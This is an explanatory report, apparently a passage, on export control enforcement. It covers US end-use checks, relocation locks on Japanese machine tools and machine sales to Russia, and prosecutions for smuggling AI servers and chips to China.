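| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks selected | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
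| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

The number of checks almost quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began on 1 October 2022, a week before BIS announced the policy. The threat of listing probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, which would have allowed more visits anyway.

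### Unfinished checks and late follow-up

Of the 642 checks in the table, which BIS selected over five years, 99 were still open in its case system when the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed them. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist responsible had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

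Because of these delays, BIS failed to act on some bad results. In five cases specialists had not opened the preliminary investigation that the rules required, and in 13 they had not put the Chinese parties on the Watch List. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each check by hand. BIS disagreed that its enforcement in China was inadequate, saying that end-use checks are only one part of it, but accepted the recommendations.

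The inspector general's other audit, published in May 2026, looked at diversion to Russia and Belarus. It covered 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, many in countries that smugglers might send goods through. Officials rated 544 (80 percent) favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The favourable share was close to that in the 2004 audit, although the countries and the rating system were different.

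The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found weaknesses at most stages of the end-use check process. BIS had a written strategy for choosing targets, but most of the eight specialists did not mention using it, and one did not know of it. One specialist searched exports from the past 12 months, while another searched exports from the past five years. The specialists searched through millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

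The files often contained too little information for a supervisor to judge whether a rating was right. The auditors examined 157 checks in detail, including every unfavourable and unverified one, and found that 111 lacked supporting records in the case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of them but could find nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip report.

BIS was also slow to act on unverified results. Of the 94, it added 15 parties to the Watch List only after more than two months. Some were added within a year and others much later, with one wait lasting 706 days.

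BIS made little use of the public Unverified List either. It listed none of the 29 parties with unverified results in fiscal 2022, and eight of 65 in 2023. In one case, the buyer had not answered a request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing the buyer, but the specialist never proposed it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

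A 2020 audit had already found that specialists chose targets inconsistently and that some checks stayed open for years. BIS wrote new guides in response, but they mostly covered how to enter data.

BIS replied that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks had ended without a favourable rating, and argued that this showed the checks detected problems. It also objected to comparing its checks with all US exports, since most exports are outside its authority or pose little risk. Both points have some merit, though an unverified result may only mean that officers could not reach anyone at the site. BIS refused to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push officers to rush their checks. The auditors answered that BIS already set annual targets for checks.

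### Officers and money

BIS had 11 export control officers abroad in fiscal 2022 and 2023, supported by one analyst and by two agents who travelled from the United States. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* noted that a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. In June 2025 BIS had only 12 officers and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

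BIS's enforcement capacity has since grown. Its enforcement unit received $87 million in fiscal 2025 (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*) and $122 million in fiscal 2026. By July 2026, it had 25 officials overseas. That month, BIS head Kessler asked Congress for $301 million for the unit in fiscal 2027, including enough posts to raise the number overseas to 65 (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". BIS requested $450 million in total, up from $235 million (Mondaq, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*).

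The number of checks has also risen. BIS made more than 1,400 in fiscal 2024, according to the text of a House bill on Congress.wiki, and 1,840 in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 of the 2025 checks took place before shipment. About a dozen officers abroad made 88 percent of that year's checks, averaging roughly 135 each, or nearly three a week. At that pace, 65 officers could make almost 9,000 a year. That would equal more than a quarter of the 30,500 licence applications BIS processed in 2025, although some checks concern goods that need no licence.

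## Machine tools that lock when moved, and Russia's purchases after 2022

An end-use check shows a machine tool's location only on the day of the visit. Several Japanese makers have tried to fill this gap with a relocation detector, which senses when the machine has been moved and stops it from running until the maker unlocks it. The maker can therefore block the machine's use at a new site years after the sale. The makers have published almost nothing about how often they have used this power, and it does not cover many of the machines that Russian arms plants can obtain.

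### From the sensor to the release code

Nobody can transport a machine tool that is still plugged in, so a detector has to work while the machine has no mains power. Engineers at Yamazaki Mazak, a large Japanese maker, filed one solution in June 2006. The design by Mizukado, Hasegawa and colleagues (2007), in *Displacement detector and machine having displacement detector*, uses a gyro sensor, which measures turning. Movers who load a machine onto a lorry and drive it away will turn it at some point, so the device looks for rotation about a vertical line. It works as follows:

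1. Someone unplugs the machine, or the power fails. A relay closes and a rechargeable battery starts the detector.
2. The detector adds up every small turn, starting from zero, and stores the highest and lowest angles reached.
3. If the gap between the two exceeds a preset limit, the detector records that the machine has moved and switches itself off to save the battery.
4. When someone next turns the machine on, its control system reads the record. If there has been a move, it shows an alarm and blocks automatic operation.
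5. A correct password or a key-operated switch clears the record.

Suppose movers turn a machine 40 degrees to the right to get it through a door, then 70 degrees back to the left. The running angle goes from 0 to 40 and then to −30. The gap between the highest and lowest angles is 70 degrees, although the machine ends up only 30 degrees from where it started. Because the detector measures this gap, it can detect a move even if the machine ends up facing the way it began. After an ordinary power cut, the gap is close to zero and the machine restarts as usual.

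Older detectors sensed vibration, and Mizukado and colleagues complained that these could not easily tell a move from an earthquake or from the machine's own cutting. Other makers have tried other sensors. A patent from DMG Mori, a Japanese-German group, *Relocation detection method and relocation detection unit*, describes an acceleration sensor with its own rechargeable battery. At Citizen, a maker of small lathes, Shinohara (2016), in *Start Limiting Device and Machine Tool*, lists satellite positioning, vibration sensing and a switch under the machine that trips when the machine leaves the floor. (Patents describe designs, and the products on sale may differ.)

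A lock's effectiveness depends on the procedure for releasing it. Citizen's design requires a new password for each release, so an owner cannot reuse an old one. But a maker that sent a password to anyone who asked would have only the owner's word for where the machine was. DMG Mori therefore sends an employee to the new site. According to DMG MORI's *Export Control*, its staff register the site's satellite coordinates and the employee's name before the visit. The employee takes the coordinates again on arrival, and the two sets must match before the machine will start. The visit also lets the employee see the building and the people in it.

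The detectors in the Mazak and Citizen patents do not report a move to anyone. The maker learns of it only when the owner asks for a code to unlock the machine. If the owner never asks, the machine is useless to its holder, but the maker doesn't know where it is.

Some existing products report their position. CSIS notes that companies can see whether their products are running in Iran and shut them down. It also examined a more ambitious system that would check the operator's identity, track what the machine was doing and allow a remote shutdown. Most interviewees wanted the manufacturer to read the data and report only anomalies, because the licensing agencies lacked the staff and technical knowledge to interpret it. Some doubted that customers would accept such a system if a foreign rival sold an equivalent machine without one.

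### Who adopted the detectors, and why

Citizen was the first to fit detectors to its machines. According to Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs*, it fitted them to machines for Asian countries in 2001 and to all new machines from April 2007. In December 2007, Mazak promised to fit them to every machine it built, "with no exceptions". Its announcement, published as American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007), described this as the first use of the technology to prevent breaches of export law, although Citizen had already used it for that purpose.

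DMG Mori now fits satellite-based detectors to all its machines but does not say when it started. Owners were complaining about locks on machines from Mori Seiki, the Japanese half of the group, by around the start of 2014.

No law required Citizen or Mazak to do this, but the Japanese government was pressing exporters on compliance. In March 2007 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), MITI's successor, sent exporters the notice *厳正な輸出管理の実施について* (2007). The UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran the year before, and Japan had seen a series of suspected export violations. METI had inspected exporters 116 times in 2006 and found that some did not keep to their licence conditions or to what buyers had promised. It welcomed some machine tool companies' introduction of relocation detectors as a sign of a positive attitude, but did not tell other companies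 to do the same.

Companies also had a recent example of how illegal exports could be punished. In the summer of 2007 Japan penalized Mitutoyo, a maker of precision measuring equipment. Quality Magazine's *Industry News* (2007) reported that the company could not export anything for six months and then faced two and a half years of restrictions on its computer-controlled measuring machines. Vernyi, who edited the trade magazine *American Machinist*, cited the case when he praised Mazak's decision in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, but he did not report that the case had prompted the decision.

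A larger case involved Horkos, a machine tool maker in Hiroshima. King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015) records that it exported about 650 machines without licences between 2000 and 2008, labelling them as lower-specification models. The machines, which appear to have had five axes, went to 16 countries. A South Korean carmaker received six in 2004, and a Chinese one received ten in 2006. Horkos employees reportedly told police that getting a licence took a long time.

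Police raided nine Horkos offices in July 2008. A year later a court fined the company 47 million yen and gave three employees and a former employee prison sentences of one to two years. METI then banned all of the company's exports for five months.

The Horkos case cannot have prompted Citizen or Mazak to adopt detectors, because both had done so before the raid. A detector would not have stopped the fraud either. Horkos lied about the machines before they left Japan, as Toshiba Machine had done in the 1980s, and a machine delivered to the address on its false papers would not lock. The case may have made METI more interested in detectors, but the only evidence is that the ministry first offered exporters an incentive to use them in November 2009, three months after it announced the ban.

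### What buyers promise and what the ministry requires

Japanese export control depends more on written promises than on sensors. A foreign buyer of a controlled machine signs an assurance before METI grants the licence. This table lists three kinds of written assurance, taken from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) and its companion leaflets.

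| Document | Promise about use | Moving, reselling or exporting the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of Assurance | No weapons of mass destruction | The supplier must agree before any export |
| Letter of Assurance | Civil use only | The supplier must agree in writing before any move, resale or export |
| End-Use Certificate | Can include extra promises, such as making no parts for military goods | The owner must consult the supplier before an export, and a second-hand buyer must sign a certificate too |

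The association asks dealers to help replace the older Letter of Assurance with the End-Use Certificate. The change removes the need for consent to every move within the country, but it also extends the promises to the machine's next owner.

An assurance lasts until the owner sells or scraps the machine. The association tells owners to contact the supplier even if they go bankrupt, merge with another company or have to move the machine to escape a disaster. Some machines carry a plaque warning that they will stop working if moved or exposed to strong enough vibration.

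METI has no authority over factories abroad, so it punishes a broken promise by withholding Japanese goods and services. According to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), the owner may be unable to buy another Japanese machine and may lose service on its other machines, even those it has used properly. A factory that resells one of its twenty Japanese machines therefore risks losing service on the other nineteen.

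METI may also ask the Japanese exporter to stop doing business with a dealer whose customer breaks an assurance, according to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For local subsidiaries and local trading companies* (2024). This gives the dealer a reason to monitor its customers. The association's *Respond to end-users of machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) suggests using visits on other business to check whether the machine is still there, whether anyone has altered it, whether the owner has changed, and whether another company in the same building does military work. A dealer's technician may visit a workshop far more often than a government inspector and knows the machines better, but the technician's employer also wants to keep the customer.

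METI linked the detectors to these assurances through its 2009 incentive, which it replaced with a revised notice the following year. Under the usual assurance, a company needed consent to move a machine between two of its own factories. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010) waived that requirement for machines with a detector, provided the machine stayed in the same country and nobody else gained ownership or the right to use it.

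The maker had to guarantee that the device would detect any move to another floor, building or site and then disable the machine. The maker also had to keep control of the password and get the exporter's consent before releasing it. The exporter promised to check at that point whether the user had broken the assurance.

The incentive shifted the check from before a machine is moved to afterward. This suits an honest owner, who can move a machine over a weekend and deal with the formalities on Monday. It also helps the exporter, because an owner with a locked machine and orders to fill has a strong reason to answer questions.

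Makers sometimes sell machines to a foreign dealer who has no customer for them yet, so METI has no end user to assess. In March 2014 the ministry announced that it would allow such sales of controlled machines to a large group of countries only if the machines had relocation detectors.

The industry objected in February 2015 in a letter from the machine tool group of CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information (*東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて*, 2015). The group accepted the rule requiring detectors for China and India, where it had made stock sales possible for the first time. It asked METI to exempt Taiwan and six countries in South-East Asia, where dealers had been able to stock machines without detectors. CISTEC's members said that the extra cost would make small lathes uncompetitive, and that firms without a local service network would have to send staff from Japan to enter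 passwords. They added that Japanese makers already did more to control machines after sale than their American and European rivals.

CISTEC also reported that METI introduced the rule because buyers of stocked machines kept breaking their assurances. CISTEC argued that METI should punish the dealers responsible instead of burdening all dealers. That would be fairer, but METI would have to discover each violation first, whereas a lock works without anyone monitoring the machine.

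### Owners' objections

Many owners dislike the locks because they cannot freely move a machine they have paid for. Moody's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes someone who owned a Mori Seiki mill outright and found that any move would shut it down until the manufacturer sent a code. Moody compares this to the digital locks on films and software. He also complains that manufacturers use the locks to help repossess machines from customers who fall behind on their leases. DMG Mori gives unauthorised sale and bankruptcy as reasons for fitting them, so the locks protect creditors as well as helping to enforce export controls.

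Mazak presented its detectors as voluntary, and Vernyi praised the company for doing more than the law required. Moody repeats another website's suggestion that the US government seemed to require the lock, but the makers' own accounts do not support this.

Buyers also worried about resale, because a second-hand machine is worth less if it may not start for its new owner. Brian Papke, the president of Mazak's American subsidiary, accepted that some customers would see it that way and that Mazak might lose business, but told Vernyi that this would not change its decision. Reducing the resale value was partly the purpose. Vernyi imagined a dealer with a client in Iran offering a manufacturer in Eastern Europe 25 percent more than the price of its new machine, no questions asked. A detector would make that machine worth little to the client.

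One anonymous reader of Moody's article had worked on machines 20 or 30 years old whose control systems came from companies that no longer existed, and wondered who would issue the unlock codes in such cases. The makers have not publicly answered. Another anonymous reader defended the locks because a precision machine needs careful levelling after a move and may otherwise produce faulty parts. That is a good reason to call a technician, but a warning on the screen would serve the same purpose.

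The makers acknowledge that false alarms are a problem, and maintenance can cause them. On the OSP300, a control system from the Japanese maker Okuma, the detector's battery holder has two connectors. Instructions on MaintainX, a maintenance website, warn that if a technician disconnects both at once while the main breaker is off, the machine will lock when the power returns and need a password.

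Shinohara's patent application for Citizen addresses a worse case, in which an earthquake sets off a customer's detector and also cuts off the maker, who would have to issue the password. An earlier design had given owners a grace period after a move, but it started automatically and could run out over a public holiday. Shinohara adds a second, temporary password that the owner can enter when work resumes. It allows a set number of sessions, for example five, and switching the machine on uses one. A timer also deducts a session after 8, 12 or 24 hours, so the owner cannot extend the allowance by leaving the machine on.

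This makes the lock more tolerable but weaker. With five sessions of 24 hours, a machine in the wrong factory could cut metal for up to 120 hours before it stopped. The application also allows several machines to share one temporary password, which is convenient after a disaster, but a leak would affect all of them.

### Evidence that the locks work

Citizen, Mazak and DMG Mori have not disclosed publicly how many machines have locked, how many unlock codes they have refused, or whether a request for a code ever led them to a diverted machine. They may have good commercial reasons, since such figures would identify some customers as suspects. But without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the locks prevent many diversions or mostly inconvenience honest owners.

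The best evidence is *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), a request that the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC sent METI that October. The two bodies acknowledged that machine tools accounted for most of the broken assurances in Japanese export control. They asked METI not to count a case as a violation if the detector had locked the machine. The exporter would prove this with three photographs, of the whole machine, the detector's status on the control panel and the serial number. METI would then treat the case as an ordinary request for consent and would not reprimand the exporter.

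The industry probably proposed a procedure for locked machines because it had come across some. The request therefore suggests that owners move machines without permission and that the detectors sometimes lock the machines when they do. It also shows that the promises and locks together had not stopped people from moving machines, six years after CISTEC reported the same problem.

It does not show that any of these owners meant to make weapons. A company that forgets the Letter of Assurance it signed eight years earlier and moves a lathe to a new workshop has broken it, just as a smuggler has. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because a smuggler who avoids Mazak machines and buys another brand does not appear in Mazak's records.

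The two bodies argued that a locked machine poses no security risk because it cannot cut anything. That is true as long as the machine stays locked. But the photographs, like an end-use check, would show the machine on only one day, and whoever has it by then might have the time and skill to fit a different control system.

### Machines in Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later, the Japanese cabinet agreed to prohibit exports to Russia of all items on the international control lists, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Tighter export control regulations based on the situation in Ukraine* (2022). The United States and the European Union imposed their own bans, and many machine tool makers stopped selling and servicing machines in Russia.

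Russian arms plants already had many foreign machines by then. A relocation detector has no effect on a machine that stays where the maker installed it, even if the plant switches from making civilian parts to missile parts. The table lists what a detector could do in different cases, inferred from how the devices work and when the makers adopted them.

| Machine | Likely effect of a relocation detector |
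|---|---|
| Installed in Russia before the invasion and never moved | None |
| Moved from one Russian plant to another | Locks the machine if it has a detector; the owner then needs a code |
| Recent Mazak, Citizen or DMG Mori machine brought in from another country | Should keep the machine from starting without a code |
| Mazak machine built before late 2007 and bought second-hand | Probably none, since few such machines would have a detector |
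| Machine from a maker that does not use detectors | None |

Trade figures cannot show how many machines belong in each row, because customs records give a machine's type, value and origin but not whether it can lock itself. Age matters a lot because mills and lathes from before 2007 are still useful, and used-machine dealers all over the world sell them.

Russia also turned to China. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that Chinese shipments of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia had grown about tenfold between February 2022 and July 2023, when they made up more than half of Russia's imports of such machines by value. This was foreseeable, because Watts and colleagues had described Chinese five-axis machines in 2009. A Russian plant that can buy a good enough machine from a Chinese maker does not need to smuggle a Japanese one and get past its lock.

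Some machines made in China are foreign brands, though. DMG Mori, for example, also builds machines in China and India, and only recently began applying its Japanese export checks to the machines built there. The share of Chinese-made machines is therefore an imperfect measure of how far Chinese firms have replaced Western and Japanese ones.

The best-known dispute over a Western maker concerns Haas Automation, a Californian company. In March 2023 the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a research group in Kyiv, accused Haas of continuing to supply Russia through its former distributor after the invasion. Haas denied this and said it had cut ties with the distributor in March 2022. In January 2025 Haas agreed to pay the US Commerce and Treasury departments a total of about $2.5 million to settle allegations that it had supplied restricted parties in Russia and China. Those allegations were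 narrower than the research group's, so the settlement does not resolve the dispute.

The European Union has tried to stop machines from reaching Russia through other countries by changing sales contracts. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods, including computer-controlled machine tools, have had to use contracts that forbid customers to re-export the goods to Russia and provide an adequate remedy if they do. Sales to some partner countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt. Like a Japanese assurance, the clause can be enforced only if the exporter finds out that the machine has gone. Even then, a trader who set up a company for a single purchase has little to lose by breaking the contract.

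A trader who resells a machine does not need the maker again, but the plant that ends up with it often needs spare parts, software and someone who can restore the machine's accuracy after a fault. Withdrawing service is therefore one of the few measures that can affect machines already in Russia, including those that have never moved. The effect is gradual and hard to measure from outside, since a plant can strip one machine to repair another, buy parts through intermediaries or train its own technicians.

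When a machine does have a detector, the loss of service makes the lock more severe. A Russian technician who changes the detector's batteries incorrectly could lock a machine that has not moved in ten years. Before 2022, the plant could have asked the maker for a password. If the maker has since left Russia and refuses to help, the mistake could leave the machine unusable.

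## AI servers diverted to China

Smugglers have been taking advanced AI chips to China since the United States began restricting their export in 2022. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that court documents and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes. In the largest case by value, a company in South-East Asia spent about $2.5 billion on AI servers. Prosecutors allege that it sent huge numbers of them on to China and that the smugglers put replicas in its warehouse for inspectors to find.

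### From chip designer to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, mostly in Taiwan. A server maker such as Super Micro or Dell builds the chips into servers, often eight to a server, with ordinary processors, memory and network links. The server maker may sell to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to the company that will run the servers in a data centre. That company may rent out the computing power, which is often lawful.

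Each firm in this chain deals with its own customer and mostly has to take that customer's word about the next buyer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Feldgoise said that every sale along the way creates an opportunity for smuggling, and that US law enforcement finds it harder to notice or stop a diversion when the chips are made abroad.

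The rules left much of the checking to these firms. For most of the time the known schemes operated, a US company could generally ship the servers to Malaysia or Thailand without a licence, so BIS received no application and no official reviewed the buyer before the sale.

### The $2.5 billion prosecution

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send American servers to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw as a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company that made the servers, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun as an outside broker and "fixer". The indictment does not name the company, but news reports identify it as Super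 Micro.

The declared buyer was a South-East Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. They allege that Liaw and Chang told its executives what to order, and that the executives helped prepare false records naming Company-1 as the end user. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States. They went to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

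By this account, the manufacturer lost custody of the servers when Company-1 took delivery, but the deception began earlier. Prosecutors allege that one of the manufacturer's founders was working to mislead the compliance team responsible for catching such orders.

The $2.5 billion is the Justice Department's figure for what Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. The department does not state how much of it reached China, although news reports often describe the whole amount as smuggled. The firmest figure is prosecutors' allegation that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is nearly six times the fiscal 2025 budget of BIS's enforcement unit.

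In August 2025 the manufacturer audited the sites where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had thousands of non-working replicas ready because the real machines were already in China. Some of the replicas were used again in December for a Commerce Department inspection, where Sun made false statements to the officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas.

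The Justice Department has not said what started the investigation or whether the replicas fooled either set of inspectors. The December visit may have exposed the scheme, or officials may have visited because they were already suspicious.

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did. Super Micro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with all three men and says its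 current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

Prosecutors widened the case on 8 December 2026 by adding a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as a defendant, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They also named Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, for the first time as one of the parties for whom the defendants allegedly diverted servers. Shao, who is a fugitive, is accused of paying for servers, arranging their shipment to China and using his own companies to hide who had ordered them. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radars, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

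Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. In the new charges, prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers and told him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If so, the hold kept Megaspeed's name off the orders but did not stop them. Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

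### Operation Gatekeeper

A smaller case in Texas has produced firmer findings because the main seller, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Court documents cited in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* put the number at more than 7,000 chips, which works out to roughly $23,000 each.

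Hsu pretended to be buying the chips for lawful resale to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods and their recipients, and the chips went to China and Hong Kong. More than $50 million of the money was wired from China, some of it through bank accounts in other Asian countries.

Custody was lost while the chips were still in the United States, much earlier than in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors charged a second man, Fanyue Gong, whose workers allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips at American warehouses under the name of a company that did not exist. The export papers then listed them as generic computer parts. A third man, Benlin Yuan, ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. He allegedly helped organise inspectors for the mislabelled chips, agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China, and discussed a cover story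 for recovering goods that federal agents had detained.

Those false descriptions also gave investigators evidence. In February 2025 BIS agents seized a shipment in Atlanta whose papers misclassified the goods. When federal agents visited a New Jersey warehouse run by Gong's company, an undercover agent watched employees changing the labels. In all, the government seized more than $50 million worth of chips. The network continued smuggling, or trying to, until May, three months after the Atlanta seizure.

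Hsu faced a maximum of ten years in prison, and the court set sentencing for 18 February 2026. In January, Gong and Yuan were in custody awaiting further proceedings, and the charges against them were still allegations.

On the day prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, subject to conditions. Critics saw a contradiction, since the government was prosecuting people for selling the same chip. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told CyberScoop that the prosecutions still made sense. She argued that the government can attach terms to the sales it allows, but it doesn't know who ends up with smuggled chips or what they use them for.

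### A reseller in California

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, a computer reseller near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a three-count indictment, and an FBI official alleged that Lui had sold the Chinese government "hundreds of millions of dollars' worth" of technology.

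Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 EarthMade bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using documents that named permitted users and destinations. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, which Lui allegedly arranged to send from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Another member of the alleged conspiracy later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. EarthMade also received more than $176 million in ten months from two Malaysian shipping companies, which is odd for a reseller because shipping companies normally charge to move goods rather than buy them.

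It is unclear whether the conversation with the Malaysian official led American investigators to Lui or only helped them later. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy charges. The indictment came almost two years after the last payments it describes. By then, the servers had probably been in use for much of their working lives.

Several other cases involve the same region. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Taiwan has indicted nine people over exports of a newer Nvidia chip, the B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

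### How many chips reach China

CSET cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner equates that to one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimates are compatible, since an even split of 450,000 chips would put 225,000 in 2024, within the CNAS range, and smuggling may have grown in 2025.

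The known cases set a minimum for the number of chips diverted, but most court documents give dollar values instead of chip counts. The table converts these values to chips using about $281,000 per server, the price implied by Lui's order, and assuming eight chips per server. For the Texas case, it uses the number of chips given in court documents.

| Case | Value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
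| Company-1, all purchases | $2.5 billion | 71,000 |
| Company-1, late April to mid-May 2025 only | $510 million | 14,500 |
| Hsu and Hao Global | $160 million | 7,000 |
| Lui and EarthMade | $300 million | 8,500 |

These figures are rough, and the Company-1 rows are probably too high because some of its servers held newer and more expensive chips. If everything Company-1 bought went to China, the three cases total about 87,000 chips, or 19 percent of 450,000. If only the $510 million worth did, they total about 30,000, or 7 percent.

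To get from known cases to a total, a researcher has to estimate how much smuggling goes undetected. In its simplest form the calculation is

total = known smuggling ÷ share detected

Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says that anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of it might be hidden. The total is twice the known amount if 50 percent is hidden, ten times if 90 percent is hidden, and twenty times if 95 percent is hidden. The smaller the share that authorities detect, the more a small error in estimating that share changes the estimated total.

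Uncertainty about the amount diverted in known cases makes the total even less certain. If Company-1 were the only known case, calculations based on the same press release could give very different totals. With $510 million diverted and half of all smuggling hidden, the total would be about $1 billion. With $2.5 billion diverted and 90 percent hidden, it would be $25 billion.

Nobody can observe the detection rate directly, but it can be estimated from how much separate discoveries overlap. If prosecutors know of six schemes and journalists know of eight, with four on both lists, the journalists have found two-thirds of the prosecutors' schemes. If they have also found two-thirds of all schemes, the total is 12, including two that neither group has found. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. The method works only if the two groups search independently. Journalists read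 indictments and prosecutors read newspapers, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the estimated total is too low.

Detected schemes may also be unrepresentative. A billion-dollar operation is more likely to be detected than a reseller who sends a few servers a month, because it involves more people, payments and shipments. Diversion in recent years is undercounted because cases take time to become public. The shipments from 2023 and 2024 in Lui's indictment became public only in autumn 2026.

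### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia used to dispute that its chips were being diverted. In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. Prosecutors date the alleged $510 million diversion to roughly the same weeks. That December, after reports that smugglers had set up data centres for inspectors to see and then taken them apart, an Nvidia spokesperson called such smuggling "farfetched", though the company promised to pursue any tip. According to the indictment, Sun was preparing replica servers for a Commerce Department officer that same month.

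After the first arrests in March 2026, the company stressed "strict compliance" with export law (quoted in Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

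The dispute has therefore moved to what Nvidia knew. Huang says the company was unaware, and a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told it, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its do-not-ship list in June 2025, a month after Huang's denial in Taipei. According to the headline of another Fortune article, Huang said that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes. This shows that Nvidia suspected Megaspeed but does not prove that Megaspeed was smuggling, and Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that it diverted chips. But he has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which has made Congress less willing to take his word. The Justice Department has not accused Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme.

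### How investigators find diverted servers

BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and the results of official visits. It has also used hidden location trackers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had placed them in selected server shipments they considered likely to be diverted. Officials put some in the packaging and others inside the servers, and used them to build cases against people and companies.

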